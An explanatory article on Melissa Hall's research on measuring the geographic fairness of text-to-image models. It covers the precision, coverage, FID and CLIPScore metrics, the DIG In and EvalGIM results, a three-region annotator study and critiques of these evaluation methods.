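# Melissa Hall's views on evaluating the fairness of generative models

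## Who Melissa Hall is and how image generators are scored

Melissa Hall is a software engineer and researcher at Meta who works on measuring whether AI systems serve different groups of people and different parts of the world equally well. Since 2024 most of her papers have been about text-to-image models, which produce an image from a written prompt such as "car in Africa". Four positions recur in that work: one overall score can hide unfairness, people from several places should judge the images, gains in realism have made images less diverse, and fairness should be tested during model development. Nearly all of this work is joint, so identifying Hall's own views requires checking who wrote each paper as well as what it found.

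### From production systems to image generators

An undated Meta AI profile describes Hall as a software engineer working on fairness and responsible AI, with degrees in electrical and computer engineering and in liberal arts from the University of Texas. Hall is the fifth of ten authors on *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which lists a more recent affiliation for her, as of March 2026, at FAIR, a research laboratory within Meta Superintelligence Labs.

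The earliest paper listed on Melissa Hall's page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, is *Fairness On The Ground*. In it, Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) described how one team at Facebook, now Meta, examined large working systems for fairness. They separated three levels of questions. Product questions concern whether a product's goals are fair to the people it affects. Policy questions concern whether the written rules suit the experience of different groups, and implementation questions concern whether models and human reviewers apply those rules equally well to everyone. In their view, statistics can answer only the implementation questions. Who should bear the harm from a mistake is a matter of values, which people have to settle openly at the other two levels.

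The paper gives the example of a hypothetical cancer clinic where doctors judge a missed cancer to be four times as bad as unnecessary chemotherapy. The least harmful rule is then to treat every patient whose chance of cancer exceeds 1/(1+4), or 20%, regardless of sex. With the paper's invented figures, that rule misses 43% of cancers among men and 22% among women. A popular fairness test requires equal miss rates, but meeting it here would make at least one group worse off and neither group better off. Choosing a measure already involves a judgement about what fairness is, and the same problem arises when testing generated images, such as pictures of stoves.

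Bakalar and colleagues also did not treat human labels as the truth. They compared reviewers' decisions with an expert's, then used signal detection theory, a model from psychology, to estimate whether reviewers applied a stricter standard to posts from one group than to posts from another. If a gap appeared, they advised looking for its cause, such as too little training data or a badly chosen target. They were sceptical of algorithms that adjust a model until it passes a fairness test. They expected work on fairness to continue for as long as the product existed. Facebook (2021), in its own summary, called fairness "a process, not simply a property of a system" and reported that its Responsible AI team had already used these and other approaches on a first set of systems.

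The ideas in this paper resemble Hall's later positions, but its sixteen authors appear in alphabetical order, so her place in the list doesn't show which ideas were hers.

Her next papers listed on dblp addressed narrower technical questions. In 2022 she was first author of a study of bias amplification and second author of a search for biases in language models. The second was her first listed work on generative systems. She was also first author of two papers from early 2023 that measured disparities between demographic groups in image classifiers and in models that link images with text. She turned to image generators that August with *DIG In* (Hall, Ross and colleagues, 2023), which compared how well five text-to-image models depicted everyday objects from different world regions.

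Hall states her views mainly in papers, and there appear to be no recorded talks or interviews. In *EvalGIM*, Hall, Mañas and colleagues (2024) also released a software library for testing image generators. The Responsible Generative AI workshop (ReGenAI) has met twice at CVPR, a large annual conference on computer vision, and CVPR's *ReGenAI* page lists Hall among the ten organisers of the second meeting, in Nashville in June 2025. For the first meeting, CVPR's *ReGenAI* (2024) page names only Adriana Romero-Soriano, a frequent co-author of Hall's, so Hall's part in it is unconfirmed.

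According to its site, ReGenAI (2025), the 2025 workshop was meant to bring together people who work on generative AI, ethics, privacy and regulation. The topics in its call for papers included how generative models perform in different cultures and places, whether they can contribute to cultural appropriation, and what human evaluation can find that numerical metrics cannot. The organisers also invited taxonomies of harm that deal with a tension between restrictive and expansive remedies. For example, a developer worried about stereotyped images can restrict the model by blocking certain prompts, or expand its range by pushing it towards more varied output. Hall's papers mostly concern the expansive kind. Ten people organised the workshop, so its list of topics is weak evidence of what any one of them believes.

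### What her place in an author list allows

In machine learning, the first author has usually done the most work and writing, and the last author has usually supervised. Readers can infer little about the authors in between from their position. Hall is first of six authors on *DIG In* and first of seventeen on *EvalGIM*, for which she is also the contact. She is also first of six on *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Hall, Bell and colleagues, 2024), a study that gathered judgements from annotators in three regions. These three papers are the best evidence of what she thinks, but they should be read with some caution, because a note in the annotator study credits two other authors, Romero-Soriano and Michal Drozdzal, with equal contributions to research and engineering leadership.

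Her place in the author list varies on other papers. dblp lists her last of nine on a 2024 paper that breaks down geographic disparities in generated images, which would fit a supervisor. She is sixth of seven on DIMCIM, a 2025 framework for testing the diversity of text-to-image models, but the order alone doesn't show whether she shared the senior role. She is a contributor on two other 2024 papers, second of six on a method for making generated images more geographically varied and third of eight on a study of the trade-offs among consistency, diversity and realism. She is also fifth of seven on *Multi-Modal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* (Chen, Ross and colleagues, 2025).

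Hall put her name to the positions in these papers, but the papers do not record whether she was the one who thought of any of them or argued hardest for them.

### Three properties and something to compare with

The scores in this work measure three properties of generated images. Realism, which some papers call quality, is how closely the images resemble real ones. Diversity is how much they vary compared with real images. Consistency is whether an image matches its prompt. A model can do well on one property and poorly on another. For example, a thousand nearly identical, convincing pictures of a gas cooker are realistic and consistent with the prompt "stove", but they are not diverse because they leave out most kinds of stove.

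Researchers score realism and diversity by comparing generated images with a reference dataset of real ones. Hall and colleagues relied mainly on GeoDE, for which residents of Africa, the Americas, East Asia, Southeast Asia, West Asia and Europe photographed 40 kinds of everyday object. Each object had to fill at least a quarter of the frame, with nothing blurring or hiding it. For *DIG In*, the team cut this to 27 objects, with 180 photographs of each per region, so that no object or region would dominate.

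Their second reference dataset, DollarStreet, was shot by professional and volunteer photographers who sought out poor and remote places. The team used about 9,000 of its images from Asia but only 2,700 from Europe. The choice of reference dataset can reverse a result. When the team added the name of a region to the prompt, most models scored worse for Africa against GeoDE and better against DollarStreet. Hall and colleagues suggest that DollarStreet's low-income settings may look more like the models' stereotypes of Africa. A high score therefore means only that the generated images match the photographs in the chosen dataset.

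Comparing images also requires a way to measure the distance between them. Researchers pass each image through a feature extractor, a trained network that turns it into a list of numbers. These numbers serve as coordinates, and images that look alike should be close together. Comparing pixels directly works poorly because moving a car slightly to the left changes many of them.

Whether they do depends on the network. The usual choice, Inception v3, was trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with few images from many parts of the world. Hall and colleagues used it because it was the standard, but warned that it may be better at recognising similarities among Western images and that it tends to favour texture over shape. In the later annotator study, they found that two newer extractors, CLIP and DINOv2, more closely matched human judgements of which objects look alike. The biases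 of newer extractors are less well explored, though.

### Precision and coverage

Once the images are turned into points, both scores are calculated by counting. Suppose there are $M$ real images and $N$ generated ones, with $g_i$ denoting the $i$-th generated image. The neighbourhood of the $j$-th real image, $B_j$, is a sphere centred on that image, with a radius equal to the distance to its $k$-th nearest real neighbour. The researcher fixes $k$ in advance.

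Precision, the measure of realism, is the share of generated images that lie in at least one neighbourhood:

$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{\,g_i \in B_j \text{ for some } j\,\}$$

Coverage, the measure of diversity, is the share of real images whose neighbourhood contains at least one generated image:

$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\{\,g_i \in B_j \text{ for some } i\,\}$$

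The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 when it is false. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Suppose there are four real images whose neighbourhoods do not overlap, and a model generates five images. Four of the five fall into the same neighbourhood and the fifth falls outside all of them. Precision is 4/5, because four of the five generated images are close to a real image. Coverage is 1/4, because only one of the four real images has a generated image near it. Most of the generated images look real, but they show little variety. If those four images had fallen into four different neighbourhoods, precision would still be 4/5 but coverage would be 4/4.

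The gaps between neighbourhoods are a simplification. The rule for the radius makes every sphere reach at least one other real image, so in practice neighbourhoods overlap and a single generated image can cover several of them. If the cluster of four had landed where two spheres overlap, coverage would have been 2/4.

Hall and colleagues gave reasons for not using two other metrics, recall and density. Recall, which is usually paired with precision, is calculated using spheres around the generated images, so a model that produces strange but scattered images can appear more diverse than it is. Density, proposed as an improvement on precision, gives more weight to generated images that fall where real ones are tightly packed. This would be a problem when comparing regions, because a region with wide economic differences has more varied houses and cars, and its photographs may be more spread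 out.

Precision does not remove this problem entirely. Spread-out photographs also have larger spheres, which generated images fall inside more easily, so a region can gain some precision from the variety of its reference images alone. The size of the reference dataset also matters, because a very large one has more kinds of image to cover and a very small one gives a poor estimate of where real images lie.

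### FID and CLIPScore

The best-known score for image generators is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which dates from 2017. It uses the same Inception v3 coordinates but does no counting. The researcher computes the average position of the real images, $\mu_r$, and a matrix $\Sigma_r$ that describes how they spread in each direction, does the same for the generated images, and measures how far apart the two summaries are:

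$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term grows when the average position of the generated images differs from that of the real ones, and the second grows when their spread differs. ($\text{Tr}$ means the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.) A lower score is better, and zero means that the two summaries are identical. Unrealistic images and monotonous ones can both raise the score, so a developer can't tell from the score alone which fault the model has.

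Consistency needs no reference dataset. CLIPScore uses CLIP, a network trained to place images and texts in a shared space, with matching pairs close together. If $v$ is the position of the generated image and $t$ the position of the text, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{CLIPScore} = \frac{v \cdot t}{\lVert v \rVert\,\lVert t \rVert}$$

In *DIG In*, Hall and colleagues compared each image with the object's name alone, even when the prompt also named a region, to limit the influence of any geographic bias in CLIP. They reported the 10th percentile for each object instead of the average, because the images that failed to show the object had some of the lowest scores. CLIP may still treat some versions of an object as more typical than others, so a large cooker with an oven could score above a camping stove even though both are plainly stoves.

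CLIPScore is also weak on longer prompts. In *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, Lin, Pathak and colleagues found it unreliable for prompts that combine objects, attributes and relations, in part because CLIP can treat a sentence as a loose collection of words. A dog chasing a cat may then score much like a cat chasing a dog. This matters less for a one-word prompt such as "bag" than for the detailed requests people often type. Partly because fixed sets of test prompts go out of date as image generators improve, Chen and colleagues explored a different approach to consistency, in which a language model that can read images interacts with the generator and judges the results.

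## Why one overall score is not enough

A model can have a good average score and still fail particular groups. Hall and her co-authors therefore report results separately for each property and each region, and in one paper for separate parts of the image. Smith, Hall and three co-authors applied an early version of this idea to text in *I'm sorry to hear that* (2022), which introduced HolisticBias, a test for language models built from 594 identity terms in 13 categories, including age, religion and disability. Combining the terms with nouns and 26 sentence templates gives 459,758 sentences. BlenderBot 2.0, a chatbot from Meta, answered some plain self-descriptions with misplaced sympathy, which gave the paper its title. A shorter list would miss such replies if it left out the terms that trigger them.

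### Region by region, object by object

*DIG In* applied the same reasoning to images, with three indicators. The Region Indicator measures precision and coverage across all the images a model generates for one region. The Object-Region Indicator does the same for one object in one region, such as stoves in West Asia. The Object Consistency Indicator averages the 10th-percentile CLIPScores of the objects.

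In May and June 2023, Hall and colleagues tested five image generators. Three were latent diffusion models (LDMs), including open copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 and a paid service similar to 2.1. The other two were GLIDE, which is open, and a paid model that generates images from CLIP image embeddings. The team prompted each model with an object's name alone ("stove"), with a region ("stove in West Asia") and with a country. To match the trimmed GeoDE dataset image for image, each model generated 29,160 images for each type of prompt.

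The regions' overall scores were similar when the prompt named no place, but when it named a region, images for Africa, West Asia and East Asia tended to have lower precision and coverage than those for Europe and the Americas. Generated images of cars "in Africa" almost all showed boxy SUVs in rural or desert-like scenes, which are rare among GeoDE's photographs. Naming a country instead of a region raised coverage for most regions in every model except GLIDE, usually with little loss of precision.

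Results were much worse for some objects than for others. For stoves, a single model's precision differed by up to 70% between regions. Two of the models generated indoor freestanding stoves or fireplaces for Europe and mostly rudimentary outdoor ones for Africa and West Asia. Few of these designs are common in GeoDE.

Some gaps between regions come from the reference photographs, not the model. When the prompt is just "dog", the evaluator compares the same kind of generated dog with every region's photographs, so a consistent difference between regions must come from the photographs. Coverage for dogs tended to be lower in West Asia, where more of GeoDE's photographs show dogs lying by grass, seen from above. A gap that appears only when the prompt names a region is better evidence of a stereotype in the model.

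Adding a region to the prompt lowered consistency in all five models, but the weakest region varied by model. The CLIP-based model did worst for Africa, while the paid LDM 2.1 did worst for Europe and often left out the requested object.

Both versions of LDM 2.1 tended to have lower precision and coverage than the older LDM 1.5, even though LDM 2.1 had about five billion training images and LDM 1.5 had two billion. Hall and colleagues suspected that extra training on attractive pictures had made the newer model's images less like ordinary photographs, but they did not test this.

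### Separating objects from backgrounds

A low score for generated images of cars in Africa doesn't show whether the problem is the cars or the desert behind them. Sureddy, Padalia and colleagues (2024) built a method to find out, Decomposed-DIG, in *Decomposed evaluations of geographic disparities in text-to-image models*. The paper lists Hall as one of three authors who directed the work.

The method starts with software that finds the named object and traces its outline. A feature extractor then processes the image as a grid of small squares. The researchers made the extractor ignore every square that contained no part of the object when calculating the object score, and every square that contained any part of it when calculating the background score. They then calculated precision and coverage as before. Images in which the software found no object still counted towards the object score,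 so leaving the object out did not improve a model's score.

The team tested only LDM 1.5, with two ways of naming the region:

| Score | "Car in Europe" | "European car" |
|---|---|---|
| Object precision, average | 0.617 | 0.665 |
| Object coverage, average | 0.377 | 0.390 |
| Object coverage, worst region | 0.352 | 0.344 |
| Background precision, average | 0.481 | 0.466 |
| Background coverage, average | 0.383 | 0.461 |
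| Background coverage, worst region | 0.278 | 0.423 |

With the original wording, average coverage was almost the same for objects (0.377) and backgrounds (0.383), but background coverage varied much more by region. Background coverage for Southeast Asia, the best region, was twice that for Africa, the worst. For objects, the best region scored only 1.2 times as high as the worst.

Scores for whole images had hidden some of these failures. A real photograph of a boxy car in front of grey concrete could count as covered because a generated image showed a similar car in a completely different setting. The separate background score revealed this mismatch. The object score showed that real photographs of red sedans in Africa had no generated counterpart. The researchers looked through all the generated cars for Africa and found no red sedans, and more than 90% of the cars were dirty and rusty.

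This diagnosis led to the change of wording. The prompt "car in Europe" might lead a model to show as much European scenery as possible, whereas "European car" keeps the focus on the car. The new wording raised the worst region's background coverage by 52% and the average by 20%, while average background precision fell by 3%. This is an easy fix, but the evidence for it comes from one model and one pair of phrasings. In an earlier small trial in *DIG In*, writing prompts in Arabic, Hausa and Zulu had not helped, as the images were still stereotyped and often failed to match the prompt.

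### What FID conceals

FID mixes realism with diversity, and a simplified case shows why that matters. If each image had only one coordinate, FID would reduce to

$$(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$$

where $\mu$ is the average position and $\sigma$ the spread. Suppose real images have an average of 0 and a spread of 2. One model produces images with an average of 0 and a spread of 1, so they are typical but monotonous. Another produces images with an average of 1 and a spread of 2, so they are varied but off target. Both models get an FID of 1, although they need opposite repairs.

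*EvalGIM* found the same problem with real models. Hall and colleagues ranked four generations of latent diffusion model (1.5, 2.1, XL and 3) on four datasets. LDM 3 had the worst FID on all four datasets but ranked highest for precision, which measures realism. LDM 1.5 did well on FID, probably because its images were diverse and not because they were realistic. A developer who relied on FID would therefore have rejected LDM 3, despite its realism.

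Even with separate scores, the models' ranking changed with the dataset and the metric. LDM 3 was among the best for coverage on GeoDE but the worst on ImageNet and on COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. On GeoDE and ImageNet, the least consistent model was LDM 3 by a narrow margin according to CLIPScore, but LDM 1.5 according to VQAScore, which uses an image-reading model to check whether the picture shows what the prompt describes.

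A regional analysis in the same paper qualifies the earlier finding about newer models. LDM 3 recovered most of the realism and diversity that its predecessors had lost, but precision improved more for Southeast Asia and Europe than for West Asia and Africa. LDM 3's coverage for Africa was also still lower than LDM 1.5's, which a global average would not have shown.

### Which photographs count as the truth

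The strongest evidence against these scores is the reversal in *DIG In* described earlier, in which naming the region lowered Africa's scores when images were compared with GeoDE but raised them when the comparison was with DollarStreet. Income is only part of the likely explanation. DollarStreet also sets no minimum size for the object, so its photographs tend to show more of the surroundings. A model that always places African cars on dirt roads can therefore look biased when compared with one set of real photographs and reasonably accurate when compared with the other.

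Hall and colleagues accept that an unreliable reference dataset can skew the conclusions. They say they used two independently collected datasets for this reason, and that the results make sense once readers consider whom and what each dataset shows. They also ask evaluators to check how a dataset portrays each group before using it, and to keep looking at the images. This is sound advice for reading the scores, but evaluators still have to decide whether "Africa" should mean the homes of GeoDE's contributors, the poorer homes in DollarStreet or some mixture.

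Equal scores for every region would not prove that a model is fair. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), researchers from Google and several universities call results split by group critical for assessing fairness, but show that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data accurately reflect real-world disparities. Their argument is about machine learning in general, but it applies here because a model could match DollarStreet equally well for every region by reproducing the wealth differences that the dataset's photographers sought out.

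The metrics themselves are also flawed. In *All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*, Räisä and colleagues (2025) ran such metrics through simple checks with precise passing criteria, and every metric failed many of them. They concluded that none is suitable for judging a model in absolute terms. In response, *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) introduces revised versions of two of the metrics. Until a better metric is established, a coverage of 0.28 means little by itself. Comparing it with another region's 0.56 from the same test is more useful, though the reference photographs may account for part of the difference.

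### The case for a single score

*A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) recounts that single scores became popular with researchers as a way to compare two models, although they left out much of the information. A developer who saves hundreds of versions of a model during training has to pick one, and a single score such as FID ranks them. Separate scores for realism and diversity may not produce a ranking, because if one version is more realistic and another more diverse, someone must first decide how much realism to give up for diversity.

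Splitting results by object and region also produces many more scores. With 27 objects, six regions and two scores, the Object-Region Indicator yields 324 values for one model and one type of prompt, and some will look bad by chance. Each precision score rests on 180 generated images. If the true value is near one half, random variation moves the score by about four percentage points, so a gap of less than ten points between two regions may be noise. The 70% gap for stoves is far too large to dismiss as noise. In *EvalGIM*, Hall and colleagues concede that large tables are hard to act on, so they choose a few scores and one type of chart for each question a developer might ask.

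A developer who needs one number can use the worst region's coverage instead of an average. It can rank models just as FID does, and a gain for Europe cannot cancel a loss for Africa. It is noisier than an average and ignores improvements in other regions, so it works better as a minimum standard than as the only target.

### When the prompt decides the verdict

Splitting results by group is not enough if the test uses only one kind of prompt. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) demonstrated this in *Position: Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*. They used four kinds of request to ask a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four jobs, then counted how often the answers contained words from a list of stereotypes. Their illustrative rule flags the model if the rate for any of the four groups exceeds 5%.

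The highest group rate was 6.5% for descriptions of job applicants, 23% for story continuations, 13% for notes on workplace incidents and 4% for personnel memos. An auditor who tested only memos would have passed a model that a test of stories alone would have flagged for all four groups. When the results were averaged over all four kinds of request, the groups looked nearly identical, with no gap above six percentage points on any measure. The highest rate also varied by chance, from 9.4% to 12.5% when the same prompts were repeated with different random seeds.

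Vladimirova and colleagues propose that developers and researchers publish a "Fairness Card" with any fairness claim. It would list the prompts, groups, settings and scoring method, and explain how the test counted refusals to answer. They discuss the objection that the card could become a box-ticking exercise, and admit that a company could choose flattering prompts. They reply that the card standardises disclosure and leaves the definition of fairness open, so others can see and dispute the choices.

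Image models show similar sensitivity, though this experiment did not involve images. Changing "car in Europe" to "European car" changed a regional score by half in the same model. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) covers four recent commercial models, including GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro. It found biased depictions more often in storyboards and comics than in photo-style images, and more often with its Korean dataset than with its English one. *DIG In* varied how precisely its prompts named a place but always asked for an object in the same plain form, so the regional gaps it found may not carry over to requests for comic strips.

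### Regional gaps in newer generators

Studies from 2025 and 2026 still find strong regional patterns, using models and methods that differ from Hall's. In *GeoDiv*, Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined 160,000 images of ten everyday subjects in 16 countries, made with three versions of Stable Diffusion (2.1, 3 and 3.5) and with FLUX.1. They avoided the problem of choosing reference photographs by having one AI model write questions, such as what kind of road is visible, and another answer them for each image. The diversity score for a question is

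$$\frac{e^{H}-1}{A-1}$$

where $A$ is the number of possible answers and $H$ is the entropy of the answers, a measure of how evenly they are spread. With four road types, the score is 0 if every image shows a dirt road, 1/3 if the images split evenly between two types, and 1 if all four are equally common.

Dirt or gravel roads appeared in 77% of the car images for Nigeria, while 85% of those for the United States had paved roads. Stable Diffusion 2.1 had the most varied objects, with a score of 0.51, against 0.40 for version 3.5. This score measures how evenly a model uses a list of possible answers, while coverage measures whether generated images match the variety in a set of photographs. A model can improve on one and decline on the other, so the lower score for version 3.5 doesn't necessarily conflict with the recovery in coverage that Hall and colleagues found in LDM 3.

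GeoDiv also stresses that backgrounds are less diverse than objects, averaging 0.31 against 0.44 across the four models. This supports Decomposed-DIG less than it appears to, because GeoDE's real photographs show the same pattern on this test, with 0.42 for backgrounds and 0.60 for objects. The generated images score about three quarters as high as the real ones in both cases. This is consistent with Decomposed-DIG, where average coverage was nearly equal for backgrounds and objects, and backgrounds stood out only in the comparison between regions.

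Other problems remain when prompts are more precise. *AI's Blind Spots* (2025) reports that FLUX.1-schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large often captured real differences between specific places but produced narrow stereotypes when the prompt named only a country. *GeoFidelity-Bench* (2026) tested six generators on street views of named city blocks. The best, the older SDXL, scored 0.536 for similarity to real photographs of the block. Other real photographs of the same block scored 0.902, and even photographs from elsewhere in the same country scored 0.710.

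Training data may explain part of the pattern. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) traced the places that captions mention in three large English-language datasets. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the samples and African countries for 3.8%. But countries with more images did not reliably have more varied ones, so adding data may not be enough.

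Many commercial systems have a further source of bias because they use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt before it reaches the image model, often without the user's knowledge. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, collected the rewritten prompts from DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5 for 31 pairings of a language with a country or territory. Prompts about the United States stayed closest to the versions that named no place. The systems kept adding snow and pine trees to prompts about Finland, even when the subject was politics or advertising, and they added pyramids and pharaohs to prompts about Egypt. Prompts with Swiss and Nordic settings had the narrowest vocabulary, so the problem isn't confined to poorer regions.

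To check that the rewriting affected the pictures, Urman and colleagues gave the original and rewritten prompts to two open image models that don't rewrite prompts. The rewritten prompts produced more stereotyped images, with kangaroos for Australia and cobblestones for the United Kingdom. The main experiment covered only four English-speaking countries and one company's rewriter. When a system rewrites prompts, scoring objects and backgrounds separately can show that the backgrounds are stereotyped, but an evaluator also needs the rewritten prompt to tell whether the stereotypes came from the rewriter or the image model.

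## Whose judgement should count

Researchers usually decide whether to trust an automatic score by checking it against people's opinions. In the annotator study, which appeared in June 2024 at FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing, Hall and her colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard for testing image generators. But they also found that people's answers vary with where they live and how they interpret the question. Developers therefore need to use human judges and report who they are.

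### A study in three regions

The team recruited 15 to 25 annotators in each of Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. The annotators looked at images of bags, cars, cooking pots, dogs, plates of food and storefronts. Some were real photographs from GeoDE, and the rest came from two paid generators, LDM 2.1 and the CLIP-based model.

The study had two tasks. In the first, an annotator saw a reference image and two others, such as a real photograph of a cooking pot and two generated ones. The annotator marked which images showed the object, which of the two had an object more like the reference, and which was more appealing. In the second task, the annotator saw a single image and picked the regions that have similar objects, then did the same for the background.

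One person from each of the three regions judged each of the 15,300 sets of three images and 6,600 single images. That makes 65,700 responses, which fits the reported total of more than 65,000 annotations. The team then discarded about 13% of responses to the first task and 2% of those to the second, so the analysis probably uses about 59,000. They dropped annotators who recognised the object in fewer than 90% of the real photographs. That left 20 annotators in Africa (Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa), 17 in Europe (Great Britain, Italy, Romania and Spain) and 23 in Southeast Asia (Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand).

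Some annotators also answered a voluntary survey about how they had made their choices. The paper reports 20 responses in its abstract but 23 in its methods section, of which 5 came from Africa, 8 from Europe and 10 from Southeast Asia.

### Where people disagreed

People who lived in the region where a photograph was taken were more likely than outsiders to call its object and background representative. They often accepted ordinary things, such as a bag with no regional pattern. Results for generated images were more mixed, but outsiders often accepted stereotypes that local people rejected, such as simple cooking pots for Southeast Asia, meat and potatoes for Europe, and rural scenes with rudimentary buildings for Africa.

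The survey gives some idea why. One respondent in Southeast Asia looked for European places that were "classy or elegant". Some people relied on places they knew, while others searched Google for pictures, which can introduce the web's biases. Annotators in all three regions used common stereotypes when they explained their choices, so local judges can stereotype too.

Annotators agreed less about which image was more appealing than about which was more similar to a reference image. Hall and colleagues suggest that this is because the appeal question has no reference, so each person has to decide what is attractive. Agreement on appeal was lowest for pictures of Europe. Annotators tended to prefer new, colourful objects to rusty cars and dull pots, and some chose an image for its background, especially when the background was stereotyped. Developers who optimise for appeal may therefore unintentionally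 get more stereotypes.

Annotators sometimes disagreed about whether an object was present at all. Those in Southeast Asia rejected some generated images of "storefront in Southeast Asia" that outsiders accepted as storefronts, and the same happened with cooking pots in Africa. Local people sometimes disagreed about real photographs of cooking pots from their own region too, so a careful annotator with a narrow idea of a cooking pot could fail the quality filter's 90% test. The team needed some way to catch people who had misunderstood the task, but the filter may also have removed some genuine disagreement.

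### How well automatic scores matched people

The sets of three images also let the team test feature extractors. For an extractor $f$, a reference image $r$, a nearer image $a$ and a farther image $b$, they calculated

$$\lVert f(r)-f(b)\rVert^2-\lVert f(r)-f(a)\rVert^2$$

If the two squared distances are 9 and 2, the difference is 7, and the extractor places $a$ much closer to the reference. If they are 9 and 8.5, the difference is 0.5, and the extractor barely separates the two images. Annotators chose the image the extractor placed nearer only about half the time when the difference was small, as they would by guessing, and almost always when it was large. The advantage of CLIP and DINOv2 over Inception v3 held in all three regions, so the annotators' location mattered little for similarity.

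When the team compared an image with the object's name, a CLIPScore above a set threshold reliably meant that annotators saw the object, though CLIPScore did badly at another task. The threshold was 0.21 for real photographs and the CLIP-based generator, and 0.25 for LDM 2.1. The test worked about equally well for annotators in each region.

Comparing the image with a region's name was much less reliable. Generated images of Africa and Southeast Asia, which were often heavily stereotyped, could score two to five points higher than real photographs or generated images of Europe. Hall and colleagues advise evaluators to avoid this version of CLIPScore or use it with caution.

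### The recommendations and their limits

Hall and colleagues recommend collecting judgements from people both inside and outside the region shown. Comparing the two groups' answers can reveal stereotypes. If outsiders say that a street looks African and people in Africa say it doesn't, the image may show little more than what outsiders expect. A majority vote would hide this. With one local judge and two outsiders, the outsiders win whenever they agree. The team therefore advises against reducing such disagreements to a single yes or no.

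They also want annotators to be told clearly whether to give their own view or apply a set definition, and whether they may look things up. A developer who wants uniform answers should supply examples of what counts and what doesn't. Published results should come with the assumptions behind each score, including whose idea of appeal it reflects.

This advice is expensive to follow, as the authors acknowledge, because every image needs several judgements. The evidence for it also covers only three regions, six objects and three sources of images, with tasks written only in English. Since one person per region judged each item, a disagreement over a single image may be a difference between two individuals. Only patterns across many images can show a regional difference, and even those depend on about 20 people in each place. Three authors based in Europe or North America coded the survey answers,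 and they say in the paper that their own experiences probably biased the coding.

"In the region" is also a loose category, since an Egyptian annotator counted as local for a picture of Nigeria. The recommendations include using several annotators per region to judge whether an object is present, but they don't cover whose view should prevail when local people disagree.

### Why matching human ratings is not enough

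An automatic metric can match human judgements for the wrong reasons. In *What makes a good metric?* (2024), Ross, Hall and two colleagues examined four metrics of consistency that had all correlated well with human judgements in earlier work. They argue that a good metric must also respond to both the prompt and the image, and must not reward known shortcuts. Its results should be easy for people to interpret, and a new metric should beat simple baselines and add information that existing ones lack.

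The four were CLIPScore, TIFA, VPEval and DSG. The last three use a language model to turn the prompt into questions, such as "Is there a dog?" and "Is the dog purple?". Other models then answer the questions from the image, and the score is the share of correct answers. VPEval adds tools such as an object detector. DSG gives no credit for the dog's colour if the answering model found no dog.

None of the four had every property. CLIPScore is hard to interpret and not very sensitive to word order. The other three are easier to interpret, but a program that always printed "yes" could score well on them without seeing an image. This is because the language model mostly writes questions whose correct answer is "yes" or the first option, and image-reading models tend to give those answers anyway.

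Ross and colleagues tested this by giving the questions to a text-only model, which scored almost as well as the models that could see the images. But scores fell sharply when they replaced each image with a random one, so the metrics do use the image to some extent. They rate all four metrics as only partly sensitive to images. A weaker argument they give for this is that the scores showed almost no correlation with "visual properties". These were properties of the words in the prompt, such as how easily people can picture them, so the result is little evidence of whether a metric uses the image itself.

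Every metric also rated at least one generator above real photographs. On COCO prompts, for example, TIFA gave the CLIP-based generator 85.3% and the real photographs 83.0%. The authors suggest that real scenes may contain more detail for the metric to process. One remedy they propose is to include questions whose correct answer is "no". They left out prompts that mention people, so these results don't show whether the metrics treat different groups of people alike.

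### Defining unfairness before measuring it

A perfect consistency metric would still not measure fairness. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, argue that researchers often jump from a vague concern to a benchmark without defining the unfairness they want to detect. They ask evaluators to settle three things first: the harm or benefit at stake, the factors that can justify different treatment, and the factors that cannot. Their rule for a fair system is

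$$F(b \mid s, d) = F(b \mid s', d)$$

Here $b$ is the benefit or harm, and $F$ is its distribution. The factors that justify a difference are $d$, and $s$ and $s'$ are two groups that differ only in factors that don't justify one. People with the same $d$ should have the same prospects, whichever group they belong to.

For an image generator, the benefit might be a picture that local people recognise as an ordinary stove. The clarity of the user's prompt could justify a difference in results, but the user's region could not. The model would be unfair if equally clear prompts produced recognisable stoves less often for users in Nigeria than for users in Spain. Replacing "local people recognise" with "most people recognise" could reverse the verdict. Choosing the annotators is therefore part of defining unfairness, so evaluators have to do it before they start collecting data.

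Truong and colleagues likewise say that annotators must reflect all affected populations, and that these populations may judge a harm's severity differently from outside observers. They examined three metrics for stereotypes in generated text. One counts words that mark out a group, another compares the sentiment of sentences, and the third scores emotional words. The metrics' results aren't comparable, and none of the metrics has a defined acceptable level.

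However, defining everything in advance limits what evaluators can learn. Hall and colleagues would have learned less about how people's ideas of appeal differ if they had given annotators a fixed definition. Evaluators could first ask a varied group open questions, then use the answers to write a definition, and then build the metric. They would still have to choose between conflicting views. Truong and colleagues say that their framework makes such disagreements explicit but does not resolve them.

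### AI models as judges

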